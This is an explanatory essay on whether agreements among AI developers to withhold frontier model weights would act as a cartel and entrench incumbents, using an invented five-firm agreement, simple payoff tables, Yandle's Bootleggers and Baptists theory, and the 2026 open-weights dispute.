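# Would joint agreements to withhold AI model weights entrench incumbent firms?

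## The agreement, the charge and how to judge it

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, but the result is a set of files that are easy to copy. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware and modify it by training it further. So once a developer finishes a model, it has to decide who gets the files.

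The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells or grants access to the model. People use it through an app, or companies' software sends it requests over the internet, and they receive only its answers. Every request passes through systems the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, refuse a request, raise the price or cut a customer off. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Axios, in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), described such models as cheaper and more flexible than a "company-controlled interface", and harder to control after release. Running one still costs money because it requires computers, but requests need not pass through the developer's systems.

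Publishing weights is also permanent, and people on both sides of the argument over open weights accept this. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting open-weight models, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Dario Amodei, who runs the closed-model developer Anthropic, made the same point in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, the same month as the letter. Suppose a developer finds that its closed model helps people break into hospital networks. It can change the model, and every user then gets the changed version. A developer that has published its weights can release a safer version too, but the old copies keep working. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much either, because anyone with a copy of the weights can try to train the refusals away.

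A developer that worries about this can keep its own weights private, but that achieves little if a rival publishes, because one public copy of a dangerous model is enough to create the risk. For illustration, if five developers each have an independent one-in-five chance of publishing such a model within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If one developer commits not to publish, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent, and that developer gives up whatever users and goodwill publication would have brought it. If all five commit together, the chance falls to zero, provided nobody else can build the model. This kind of problem is called a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, although all would do better if all cooperated. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*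 (Axios, 2026) applies the term to the related problem of slowing AI development.

Leading AI developers could agree not to publish the weights of any model whose capabilities pass a set level. Critics say that competitors who agree to hold back a product are a cartel, and that the agreement would leave firms selling closed models richer and better protected from rivals.

### The example agreement

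Whether the critics are right depends heavily on terms, so it helps to have some. The following agreement is invented.

Five AI developers sign the agreement, which runs for two years. Four sell access to closed models, and the fifth publishes the weights of its models. Each promises not to publish the weights of any model that reaches a fixed score on two sets of tests, one of hacking skill and one of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. The five write the score into the agreement, and a body they fund runs the tests. Signatories may still sell access to a model that reaches the score, to anyone and at any price. Developers that have not signed have no obligations under the agreement, and the signatories make no promises about how they will treat them.

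Anyone judging such an agreement, whether a court or a sceptical reader, would need to look at six of its terms.

| Term | In the example agreement | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Four sellers of closed models and one publisher of weights | Whether the promise changes what the signatories do |
| What the threshold measures | Scores on cyber and biology tests | Whether it catches dangerous models or simply good ones |
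| Who sets and tests it | The signatories set the score; a body they fund runs the tests | Whether firms with money at stake can steer the result |
| Whether it moves | It stays fixed | How much falls above it as models improve |
| When it ends | After two years | Whether rivals lose something for a while or for good |
| What it does to outsiders | Nothing | Whether anyone can still supply what the signatories withhold |

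The capability threshold is the test result above which signatories may not publish a model's weights. A biology test can be fairly narrow, but a cyber test is harder to keep narrow because the skill of finding flaws in software overlaps with the skills of writing and repairing it, which customers pay for. A threshold meant to limit danger could then unintentionally limit how commercially useful published models can be.

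It also matters who runs the tests. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body similar to the one in the example agreement, a "Frontier AI Standards Body" that would test models before release, as Axios reported in *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Industry would fund it and the federal government would oversee it. The example agreement has the industry funding without the federal oversight, which makes it harder to defend. Even government involvement does not settle the matter, because a small firm cannot plan around a threshold it cannot see, whoever sets it. In August 2026 the White House met leading AI companies to discuss a framework for government review of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) before launch. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan yet to publish the details,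 and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) described the resentment this caused among developers with less say in the talks.

A fixed threshold stays at one level of capability while the frontier advances. A moving threshold rises with the frontier, at a distance behind it that the signatories set. The choice between them may matter little at signing but a great deal two years later, when models that were once exceptional may be ordinary and a fixed threshold would still keep the five firms from publishing them. The agreement's effect also depends heavily on the lag, the number of months by which the best open-weight model trails the frontier. If the lag is long, a short agreement may expire before it has prevented many releases.

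### The charge and the reply

The charge uses three words that people often throw around loosely. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to restrict what they supply, or how they compete, to their own profit. An entry barrier is a cost or obstacle that new firms face and established ones do not. Entrenchment is a lasting rise in the ability of established firms to keep their position against rivals and entrants. Applied to the example agreement, the charge runs:

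1. The signatories compete with one another, and together they restrict supply: none of them will publish weights above the threshold.
2. Entrants depend on what the signatories withhold. A start-up that cannot afford to train a frontier model could have built on one that it downloaded. Now it must buy access, perhaps from the firm it hopes to challenge.
3. The signatories profit, because customers who would have run a downloaded model pay for a closed one instead.
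4. Extra revenue and weaker rivals leave the signatories harder to dislodge than they were before.
5. Therefore the agreement entrenches them.

All of this is plausible. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* (Felstead, 2025), which is sympathetic to cooperation on safety, lists output restrictions among the antitrust concerns that such cooperation raises. In his statement, which is mostly a defence of Anthropic against the accusation of self-interest, Amodei grants that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He also grants that a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, though he opposes such a ban and writes that protection "has never been my goal".

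Defenders of an agreement can set out their case in the same way:

1. The agreement stops signatories from publishing only those models that pass the threshold, and these are few and near the frontier.
2. Entrants can do most of what they want with models below the threshold, which anyone may go on publishing.
3. The signatories still compete with one another on price and quality, and outsiders may publish whatever they like.
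4. The promise lapses after two years.
5. Therefore entrants face much the same barriers as before, and the signatories' position does not harden.

Amodei's proposal takes this form, though it concerns mandatory testing, not a pact among firms. He would test the most capable models, open and closed alike, and exempt less capable ones "such as those from startups and academia". More surprisingly, the open letter also provides support for this approach. Its backers advise organisations to reserve frontier-scale capability "for genuine frontier problems" and to run efficient, specialised models everywhere else. If that advice is good, a rule limited to frontier models would hardly affect most users of open weights. But the letter also says that start-ups and universities build on "advanced models" they could never train themselves, which is the critics' premise about dependence. How far these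 two claims conflict depends on how advanced a model start-ups need, and the letter gives no figures on that.

An agreement to withhold weights could prevent a disaster and still entrench the firms that signed it. Defenders of withholding usually argue that nobody can recall published weights, so caution is justified even if it has drawbacks. That may well be true, and it may be a good reason to sign, but somebody would still have to decide whether the protection was worth the entrenchment. The signatories' sincerity doesn't refute the charge either, since a start-up loses the same access whether they acted out of fear or greed.

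The reply's appeal to outsiders is its weak point, because a defender cannot claim the full safety benefit and also cite outsiders to show that nobody lost anything. If outsiders publish models as capable as those the signatories withhold, entrants keep their supply and competition survives, but the dangerous weights are public anyway and the agreement has added very little safety. If no outsider publishes anything comparable, the safety gain is real, but so is the loss of supply. A defender can claim something in between, for instance that outsiders publish comparable models a year later and that the delay is worth having.

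The charge has to be judged against a realistic alternative too. The example agreement should be compared with what the five firms would have done had they not signed, rather than with a world in which everyone publishes everything, which was never going to happen. If the four closed-model firms had no intention of publishing a model above the threshold, their promise changes nothing on the first day, and the public loses only the fifth firm's weights. The four might still gain a good deal if the fifth stops publishing. They might also gain from binding each other, in case one of them was tempted to publish a strong model to take customers from the rest. But these harms are smaller and more specific than "the industry stops sharing its models", and showing them takes different evidence.

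### From 2023 to 2026

The cartel charge predates any plan for an agreement and was at first about lobbying. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had money in AI, published an essay arguing that people who stoked fear of AI stood to gain from regulation. Fudzilla (2023) quoted him as predicting "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open source. A month later, according to Fortune (2023), he said on a podcast that big companies "basically want a government-protected cartel", with rules so heavy that nobody could enter the business without many lawyers and policy staff. Such rules would be an entry barrier in the strict sense, because a large firm could afford to comply and a new one couldn't.

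Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made the link to open models more directly that autumn. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes him as saying that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were spreading fear of human extinction. He said lobbyists had used that fear to argue for legislation that would badly damage the open-source community. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, sided with Ng. He told Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he had done some of the field's founding work, that Hinton was inadvertently helping companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open models. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. That is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the fear, but it doesn't address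 LeCun's point that even a sincere warning could help companies that wanted open models banned.

By July 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to matching the best American models and set off a dispute over open weights. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who then warned of regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the firms they are supposed to restrain. The Axios article *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* summarized the worry that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

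In all these versions, companies ask for the restraint and the government imposes it. The example agreement doesn't involve a government, so the old charge does not apply to it unchanged. Five firms can sign a contract without the legislature that Andreessen's cartel needed, so their restraint is easier to start. It is also easier to escape, because a contract binds only those who sign it.

### Withholding, slowing down and legislating

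An agreement to withhold weights differs from an agreement to slow AI development, and treating them as the same causes a good deal of confusion. Under the example agreement, the signatories may train whatever they like, as fast as they like, and sell it, but they give up one way of distributing it. An agreement to slow down would require them to give up some progress.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have worked out the most developed scheme for slowing AI development, which an article in Lawfare describes. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and work resumes when the model meets safety thresholds they set beforehand. A leading firm would give up sales under this scheme, whereas a closed-model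 firm may give up nothing under the example agreement. But a pause would deprive customers of the new model altogether, while withholding its weights would still let them rent it. Neither kind of agreement is therefore automatically worse for competition.

The Lawfare article also distinguishes a pause that firms agree on from one that each firm chooses by itself under public pressure, which raises little antitrust concern because there is no agreement. The same distinction applies to weights. If five firms each conclude privately that publishing is too dangerous, the public sees no weights released, just as under the example agreement, but any of the firms can change its mind without breaking a promise.

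*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, is a proposal about the speed of AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed it. They ask the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools for setting that speed deliberately. They do not promise to slow down, and, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they do not call for a stop or a pause. Their argument resembles the one for withholding weights jointly, which is that no company or country can do it alone.

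Unlike either kind of agreement, a law can bind firms that never consented, and a legislature, subject to lobbying, decides where the threshold lies. In 2026, Massachusetts was considering two versions of such a bill. Anthropic endorsed the version that would have required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and would have let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those terms. At the federal level, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a week in June when OpenAI published a blueprint for a national framework alongside a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. Defenders of the example agreement rely on outsiders being free to publish, and a law can remove that freedom. It can also give the decision to people who do not sell models.

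### What developers have actually signed

No developers appear to have signed an agreement of exactly the kind in the example. The nearest real agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which concerns AI in general because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for the technology (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Trump signed it with executives of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The group is a little like the one in the example, since it includes both sellers of closed models and companies that campaign for open ones. Meta and Nvidia had both backed the July letter.

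The fullest description comes from Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
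- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of these

Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes what seem to be the same four points under another name, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also uses the longer name and calls the document a path toward self-regulation.

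These accounts report no term on model weights. Neither Mascellino nor Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes anything that would forbid or require a company to publish them. Deutscher adds that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. As these accounts describe the agreement, a company could run its controls, pass its audit, report to its board and then publish a frontier model's weights.

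One provision might indirectly restrict open weights. It says companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. A developer can keep checking a closed model for as long as it sells the model, but it can check an open-weight model only until release, after which anyone can modify the weights. A strict auditor could conclude that no company can keep this promise for a model whose weights it has released, though this is only a possible reading of the wording.

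The accord also lacks the example agreement's mutual obligations between signers. Deutscher quotes the signers as believing that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to the opposite of a mutual promise. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and Duball reports no mechanism for enforcing them.

The other instruments of 2026 are less like an agreement to withhold weights. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let US officials evaluate new models before release, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). That arrangement is between companies and a government, and it concerns access for testing. In early December, several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed the Dumfries House Principles, which LaCasse, in *UK secures latest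 AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes as ten principles for "responsible development". They are unlikely to include a ban on publishing weights, because Nvidia had led the campaign against restricting open-weight models a few months earlier. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a statement by governments from November, contains the premise behind all such efforts, that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone.

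Any real agreement on weights could plausibly start with the White House accord. The six companies committed to meet regularly to settle standards and best practices, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the commitments were "a start". According to Mascellino, the text also allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A rule against publishing the most capable models could begin as one firm's habit, become a shared best practice through those meetings, and some years later become a law that binds developers who took no part in them.

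## Who would profit from the agreement

A cartel makes money by keeping something scarce. Suppose five oil producers each pump less than they would like. The price rises, and if it rises enough, all five earn more from less oil. But at the higher price, each would like to sell more than its quota allows, so cartels are hard to hold together. Investigators can look for firms that turn away profitable sales, since such a firm probably expects its rivals to do the same.

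In the example agreement, four of the five signatories make no such sacrifice, because they had no plans to publish the weights of their best models. Their promise is therefore very weak evidence of why they signed, since a firm would sign whether it feared a catastrophe or wanted to get rid of a cheap competitor.

But an agreement that doesn't change what firms do can't raise their profits either. The four closed firms gain only if the agreement stops the fifth from publishing its weights, stops one of the four from publishing later after falling behind, or grows into a norm that binds developers who never signed. Cloud companies could enforce such a norm, for instance, by refusing to host models above the threshold.

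### What the closed firms would pay

In an invented example, each of the four closed firms earns 100 a year, and the fifth firm is about to publish a model above the threshold. The release would cost each closed firm 20, because some customers would run the free model instead of renting a closed one. The publisher would gain 30, perhaps from consulting, from advertising in products built on the model, or from the developers it attracts.

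| What the publisher does | Each closed firm earns | The four together | The publisher gains | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back, unpaid | 100 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Publishes | 80 | 320 | 30 | 350 |
| Holds back for a payment of 55 | 86.25 | 345 | 55 | 400 |

The closed firms together lose 80 if the publisher releases its model, and the publisher gains only 30. If the closed firms paid the publisher between 30 and 80 to withhold it, all five would be better off than under a release. A payment of 55 would split the benefit equally between the publisher and the closed firms as a group. Customers would lose the free model they would otherwise have had.

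No closed firm would make this deal alone, because it would have to pay at least 30 to avoid a loss of 20. Two firms together could afford it, but each would prefer that the others paid. An agreement among all four solves that problem, which is one reason to be more suspicious of a joint agreement than of four separate decisions.

The bargain also depends on how much the release would cost the closed firms. If each of the four lost only 5, their combined loss of 20 would be less than the publisher's price of 30. Each would have to lose more than 7.5 for a deal to make sense. A model far behind the frontier would probably do less damage than that, so firms seeking profit would want the threshold low enough to cover models that take their customers.

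If profit explains the agreement, the fifth firm should get something for signing. Instead of cash, the closed firms could offer cheap computing, a licence to use their models, or a say in where the threshold is set. A payment would not quite prove bad faith, since a publisher could sincerely fear its own model and still be unable to afford the loss of income. But a defender of the agreement would have to explain why the firm needed paying to withhold something it thought dangerous. Signing for nothing is better evidence of sincerity but not conclusive, because the firm might have expected to gain much less than 30 or believed that a law would soon stop it anyway.

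The closed firms would gain more from a law forbidding the release than from paying the publisher to withhold the weights, because they would keep their 80 and owe the publisher nothing. Purely self-interested firms would spend up to 80 lobbying for such a law. The absence of payments therefore means less when the same firms are also asking for legislation.

The test gives a different result if the fifth firm used to publish its weights but has since stopped. It has already given up the 30 for its own reasons and now stands to lose 20 if another firm publishes, so it should be willing to sign without payment. Its signature would change as little as the other four, though it might look like a concession from the open side of the industry, because the effect depends on what the firm was planning to do when it signed.

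The four closed firms could also profit from an agreement among themselves. Suppose each has a one-in-ten chance of falling behind within two years and publishing its best model to recover. The freedom to publish is then worth 0.1 × 30, or 3, to each firm. But each also expects to lose 3 × 0.1 × 20, or 6, because the other three have the same freedom, if the losses from several releases simply add up. Each firm therefore gains 3 from a mutual promise not to publish, even if the fifth firm never signs. However, a firm that put its own chance of falling behind at three in ten would value its freedom at 9 and refuse.

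### The firm that falls behind

A firm with a second-rate model loses little in sales by giving it away, because customers who can rent a better model would not pay much for it. Publishing the model also takes revenue from the leaders and may win over developers who would otherwise have built on a competitor's product.

Meta is the main example. It launched its open-weight Llama models in February 2023. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Llama gave Meta influence over what other developers built, even while its rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. Fortune (2024) described the release of Llama 2 as the start of a "remarkable comeback". By the summer of 2024, Llama 3 had mostly caught up with closed models in speed and accuracy, and its largest model matched or beat them on several benchmarks.

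Meta then switched to a proprietary model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, which by then had met with a "middling reaction". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised open models would follow. In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop, and said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Nolan suggests Meta may be returning to openness to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

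This record fits the theory, but not perfectly. A trailing firm has a reason to publish, yet Meta, which was also behind in April, chose to keep Muse Spark closed. Perhaps it hoped that a model built from scratch would sell, or perhaps its leaders disagreed.

Meta, like Google, can also pay for AI with advertising revenue, as *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out, whereas other developers depend mostly on what customers pay for their models. A fall in the price of access would therefore hurt Meta less than it would hurt Anthropic. If Meta were the fifth signatory in the example, a promise not to publish Muse Spark 1.2 would be a real concession, provided the model reached the threshold. Meta would have given up almost nothing by making the same promise in April about the first Muse Spark.

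### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, most large AI companies had to take a public position on open weights within a few days, so their positions can be compared with their incomes.

On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* describes what followed. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building the model by training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a technique called distillation. Moonshot denied it. Officials had been considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and nearly 200 start-ups wrote to Trump asking him not to cut off the models they built on. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete fiercely for customers, were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

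The letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" was published on 24 July. The version that Nvidia first published has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, the French developer Mistral and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It argues that open weights create competition among developers and among firms that sell chips, cloud computing and applications, and that they keep customers from being locked into a single provider. It warns that concentrating AI behind a few closed models would weaken competition and leave critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

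OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories of the open-weights letter. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the weekend. By 28 July the list included Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August. The August list also includes the chip makers AMD and Intel and the cloud company CoreWeave, but still not Anthropic.

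David Sacks made the accusation most bluntly. He had left his post as White House AI adviser in March and moved to the president's council of science and technology advisers, Reuters reported. He wrote that the whole industry except Anthropic had come out for open-source AI, then added, "They won't stop until they kneecap open source" (The Next Web, *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*). Sacks also wrote that the leading closed developers wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Bill Gurley, a partner at the investment firm Benchmark, said more mildly that open weights competed with Anthropic's economic strategy. In August, Sacks was still accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture (Fortune, 2026).

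In the statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He denied wanting to be protected from competition by a ban on American businesses using Chinese models. He argued that such a ban would not stop attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

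That answer deserves some weight because Amodei was rejecting a measure that, by his own account, would have made his company money without making anyone safer. A firm that cared only about profit would have had reason to support it. But he rejected it after three days of public criticism, and if the ban was unlikely to pass, Anthropic may have given up little by opposing it. Amodei says anyone who had read his earlier writing already knew his position.

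The measures he did support are harder to judge. He wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, crack down on large-scale distillation and make safety testing mandatory. The first two would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic had a particular interest in the second, because the White House had just named its model as the one Moonshot copied. There is also a safety argument for each measure. He worries, for example, that a capable model could help someone weaponize a virus quickly while a defence would take years. Where a measure could serve both safety and Anthropic's profits, his support for it doesn't show which mattered more to him.

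The Next Web also pointed out that Anthropic had taken the opposing position in June, after the government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not enforce a nationality rule, so it switched both models off worldwide. It objected that the capability that prompted the order was already widely available from other models. The letter's backers could make much the same argument about open weights. The Next Web considered the two positions compatible, because selling access to a model is different from publishing it, but also "extremely convenient" for Anthropic.

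None of this settles what Anthropic would want from the example agreement. Amodei's denial concerned a legal ban on open-weight models, whereas the agreement is a promise among developers not to publish their own most capable models.

### What the letter's signatories stood to gain

The letter's signatories had business interests too. Running an open-weight model takes chips, which many customers rent from a cloud company. When the model is free, customers have more to spend on chips. Economists call such products complements because people buy more of one when the other gets cheaper. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* says that how a company makes money "can help predict its position on open-weight AI".

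Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, describes what several signatories might gain. OpenAI and Anthropic are among Nvidia's big customers but are trying to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips, so users of open models could eventually become Nvidia's main market. Replit sells a platform for building software with AI and made no models itself at the time, so it benefits when models are cheap. Its president, Michele Catasta, said Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Forlini suspects that OpenAI, which had recently had to work closely with officials before releasing a model, mostly wanted the government to stop deciding which models companies may release.

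Amazon has conflicting interests. It should want closed models to stay expensive because it is Anthropic's largest investor, but it also sells cloud computing and so should want models to be free. Its decision to sign the letter suggests that the cloud business mattered more, although it may have signed simply as a courtesy to customers.

OpenAI and Google, like Amazon, gave up little by signing the letter, which opposes government restrictions on open weights but doesn't require anyone to publish any. OpenAI and Google still generally keep their most advanced models closed. A closed firm would give up about as little by promising not to publish its weights.

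Chip makers could also prevent the agreement in the invented example. Suppose a chip maker would earn an extra 60 if the fifth firm published. It would pay the fifth firm up to 60 to publish, and with the 30 from the release, that firm could get as much as 90. The closed firms can offer at most 80, so the fifth firm would publish. Real chip makers may not pay that much, but some very rich companies would work against a cartel of closed developers.

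Even the closed firms' gain is less certain than the example suggests. Axios notes that free models could reduce OpenAI's and Anthropic's profit margins, but that restricting those models might too, because more expensive AI would slow adoption. The example omits this effect because it holds the closed firms' other sales constant.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Economists have a standard account of rules that attract both sincere and self-interested support. Bruce Yandle named it in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut legal competitors for a day. As a young government economist, Yandle had been surprised to find that industries sometimes feared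 losing costly rules.

Yandle returned to the idea in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), writing that Baptists may care mostly about the principle, but bootleggers care about the details. Bootleggers would not have backed a law against drinking on Sunday, because they wanted less competition but just as many drinkers.

That distinction is useful for judging the example agreement. The signatories may not publish a model that passes the threshold, but they may sell access to it "to anyone and at any price". Someone worried about hacking and biological weapons would presumably want limits on those sales too, such as checks on customers, while someone worried about competition from free models would be content with the agreement as written. The term makes some sense for safety, because closed access allows monitoring. But the agreement leaves that monitoring to each firm's discretion,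 which an agreement drafted only by people worried about misuse probably wouldn't do.

Yandle's best parallel is from the early 1990s, when American courts and regulators restricted logging in the Pacific Northwest to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to limit logging on 320,000 acres, but the restrictions also closed more than five million acres of federal timberland to loggers, and lumber prices soared. Weyerhaeuser's profit for the first quarter of 1992 rose 81 percent from a year earlier, to $86.6 million. The company had employed biologists to look for owl habitat on land it did not own. Like the four closed firms, Weyerhaeuser gave up far less than its competitors' customers lost.

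Weyerhaeuser's profits didn't make the owls any less endangered, however, nor did they show that the logging restrictions were a good idea. Yandle's theory explains how a rule attracts enough support to survive, not whether it does more good than harm. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of the theory by a former government economist, calls the phenomenon universal. If so, finding a bootlegger behind a rule doesn't help us judge whether the rule is a good one.

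Each side of the open-weights dispute includes people who would profit from its position and people who would not. Among supporters of open weights, researchers want models they can take apart and study. The non-profit Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that American developers should compete on quality and reliability, and should not ask the government to keep open-source rivals out of the market. These supporters gain little or nothing from chip sales, but some companies on the same side gain a great deal. On the other side, many of the employees who want AI development to slow down could lose money if it does. Almost every argument on the subject would profit someone, so dismissing arguments for that reason would leave very few to consider.

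Motive is a good reason to look closely at an agreement's effects, and it helps in deciding where to look, but it doesn't show what those effects are. Even an agreement made out of greed may do no harm to competition if it changes nobody's behaviour.

### Whether a cartel would hold

In *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) thinks AI companies are unlikely to form a cartel like that of the oil exporters, who agree how much to produce. Her reasons are that Zuckerberg wants no part of one and that cutthroat competition seems "hard-coded into tech executives". According to Semafor, Zuckerberg argued in July that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions".

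Hoffman and several others who reached similar conclusions that month were writing about proposals to slow AI development. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and Trump's opposition among the obstacles. In Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026), Zack Kass says the large companies want something like a cartel but also calls coordinated safety efforts "a very hard problem". Both claims may be true, since many firms that would like a cartel can't organize one.

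An agreement to withhold weights would be easier to keep than an agreement to slow down, because a closed developer's managers would not have to explain lost sales to investors. Cheating would also be obvious, since no firm can publish a model secretly, whereas a member of an ordinary cartel can secretly cut its price for a favoured customer.

Punishing a signatory that publishes its weights is harder. Oil producers can respond to an overproducing member by flooding the market until it gives in, and then cut production again. Signatories to the example agreement can't withdraw a rival's published weights. They could publish their own in retaliation, but each would destroy its own sales to punish a firm that had probably fallen behind and had few sales left to lose. Paying by instalment would work better, because a firm that receives 55 each year would lose the later payments if it published.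 A firm that receives the whole sum at the start could publish anyway and keep the money.

Paying one publisher may encourage others to seek payment. Suppose three firms could each publish a comparable model. The first release would cost the closed firms 80, and later ones would do no further damage. Each of the three would gain 30 by publishing, so each will want at least 30 to hold back. Paying all three would cost at least 90, which is more than the closed firms have to lose, so the bargain that worked with one publisher fails. Any developer that stays outside the agreement, including the Chinese ones, adds to the number of firms that would have to be paid.

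Price competition among the signatories could also erase whatever they gained, since the example agreement lets each firm set its own prices. Meta priced its closed Muse Spark 1.1 below comparable models, and Zuckerberg complained that other developers had "very high margins". If a closed competitor takes the customers that a free model would have taken, the four firms have preserved very little by withholding weights. This weakens the profit motive considerably, but only where some closed firm wants to undercut the others.

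Yandle observed that bootleggers can rely on Baptists to watch over enforcement. The Baptists here are safety campaigners, worried employees and perhaps governments, and they might hold the agreement together. They would object loudly if a signatory published a model above the threshold, and the closed firms wouldn't have to pay them to do it, whereas an ordinary price-fixing cartel has no such volunteers.

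The signatory most likely to break the agreement is one that falls behind. It gains the most from publishing its weights and has the least to fear from retaliation, so it may decide that catching up justifies breaking its promise. Firms can also change their minds well within two years. Meta launched its closed Muse Spark in April 2026, and by August it was planning to publish the weights of a later version.

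## What competition loses when weights are withheld

If the closed firms gain by keeping a strong model unpublished, customers and smaller companies are worse off. How much worse off depends on how open weights affect competition today.

Openly released weights help competition in three ways. Many companies can run the same model and sell access to it, which pushes its price towards the cost of the computing. New firms can build products and further models on it. And customers can more easily leave a supplier they dislike.

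### Many sellers of one model

Any company with enough chips can download an open-weight model, run it and sell access to it, but only the developer and the partners it licenses can do this with a closed model. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, give examples from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models and lists what each host charges. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold OpenAI's GPT-5, while 16 companies sold DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was available in five places at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. According to MIT Sloan, Nagle compares the hosts of open models to Red Hat, which sells support for the free operating system Linux.

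Hosts charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. In the summer of 2025, customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, or 87 percent less. Those averages don't account for differences in model quality, but *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found the same 87 percent gap across 152 models after controlling for their scores on an index of eight benchmarks. The paper also found that the number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 over roughly a year, mostly because new hosts joined to sell open models.

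Competition among hosts may not explain the whole gap. Closed models may be better in ways that benchmarks miss, and their developers have to recover the cost of training, while hosts of other developers' models do not. In Nagle and Yue's data, open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Demirer and colleagues also found hosts charging very different prices for identical weights, which shouldn't happen in a perfectly competitive market. Faster hosts charged more, which explains some of the difference. A host that charged 10 percent less for a model handled roughly 11 percent more tokens, partly because customers respond to price and partly because OpenRouter's software favours cheaper hosts unless the customer chooses one.

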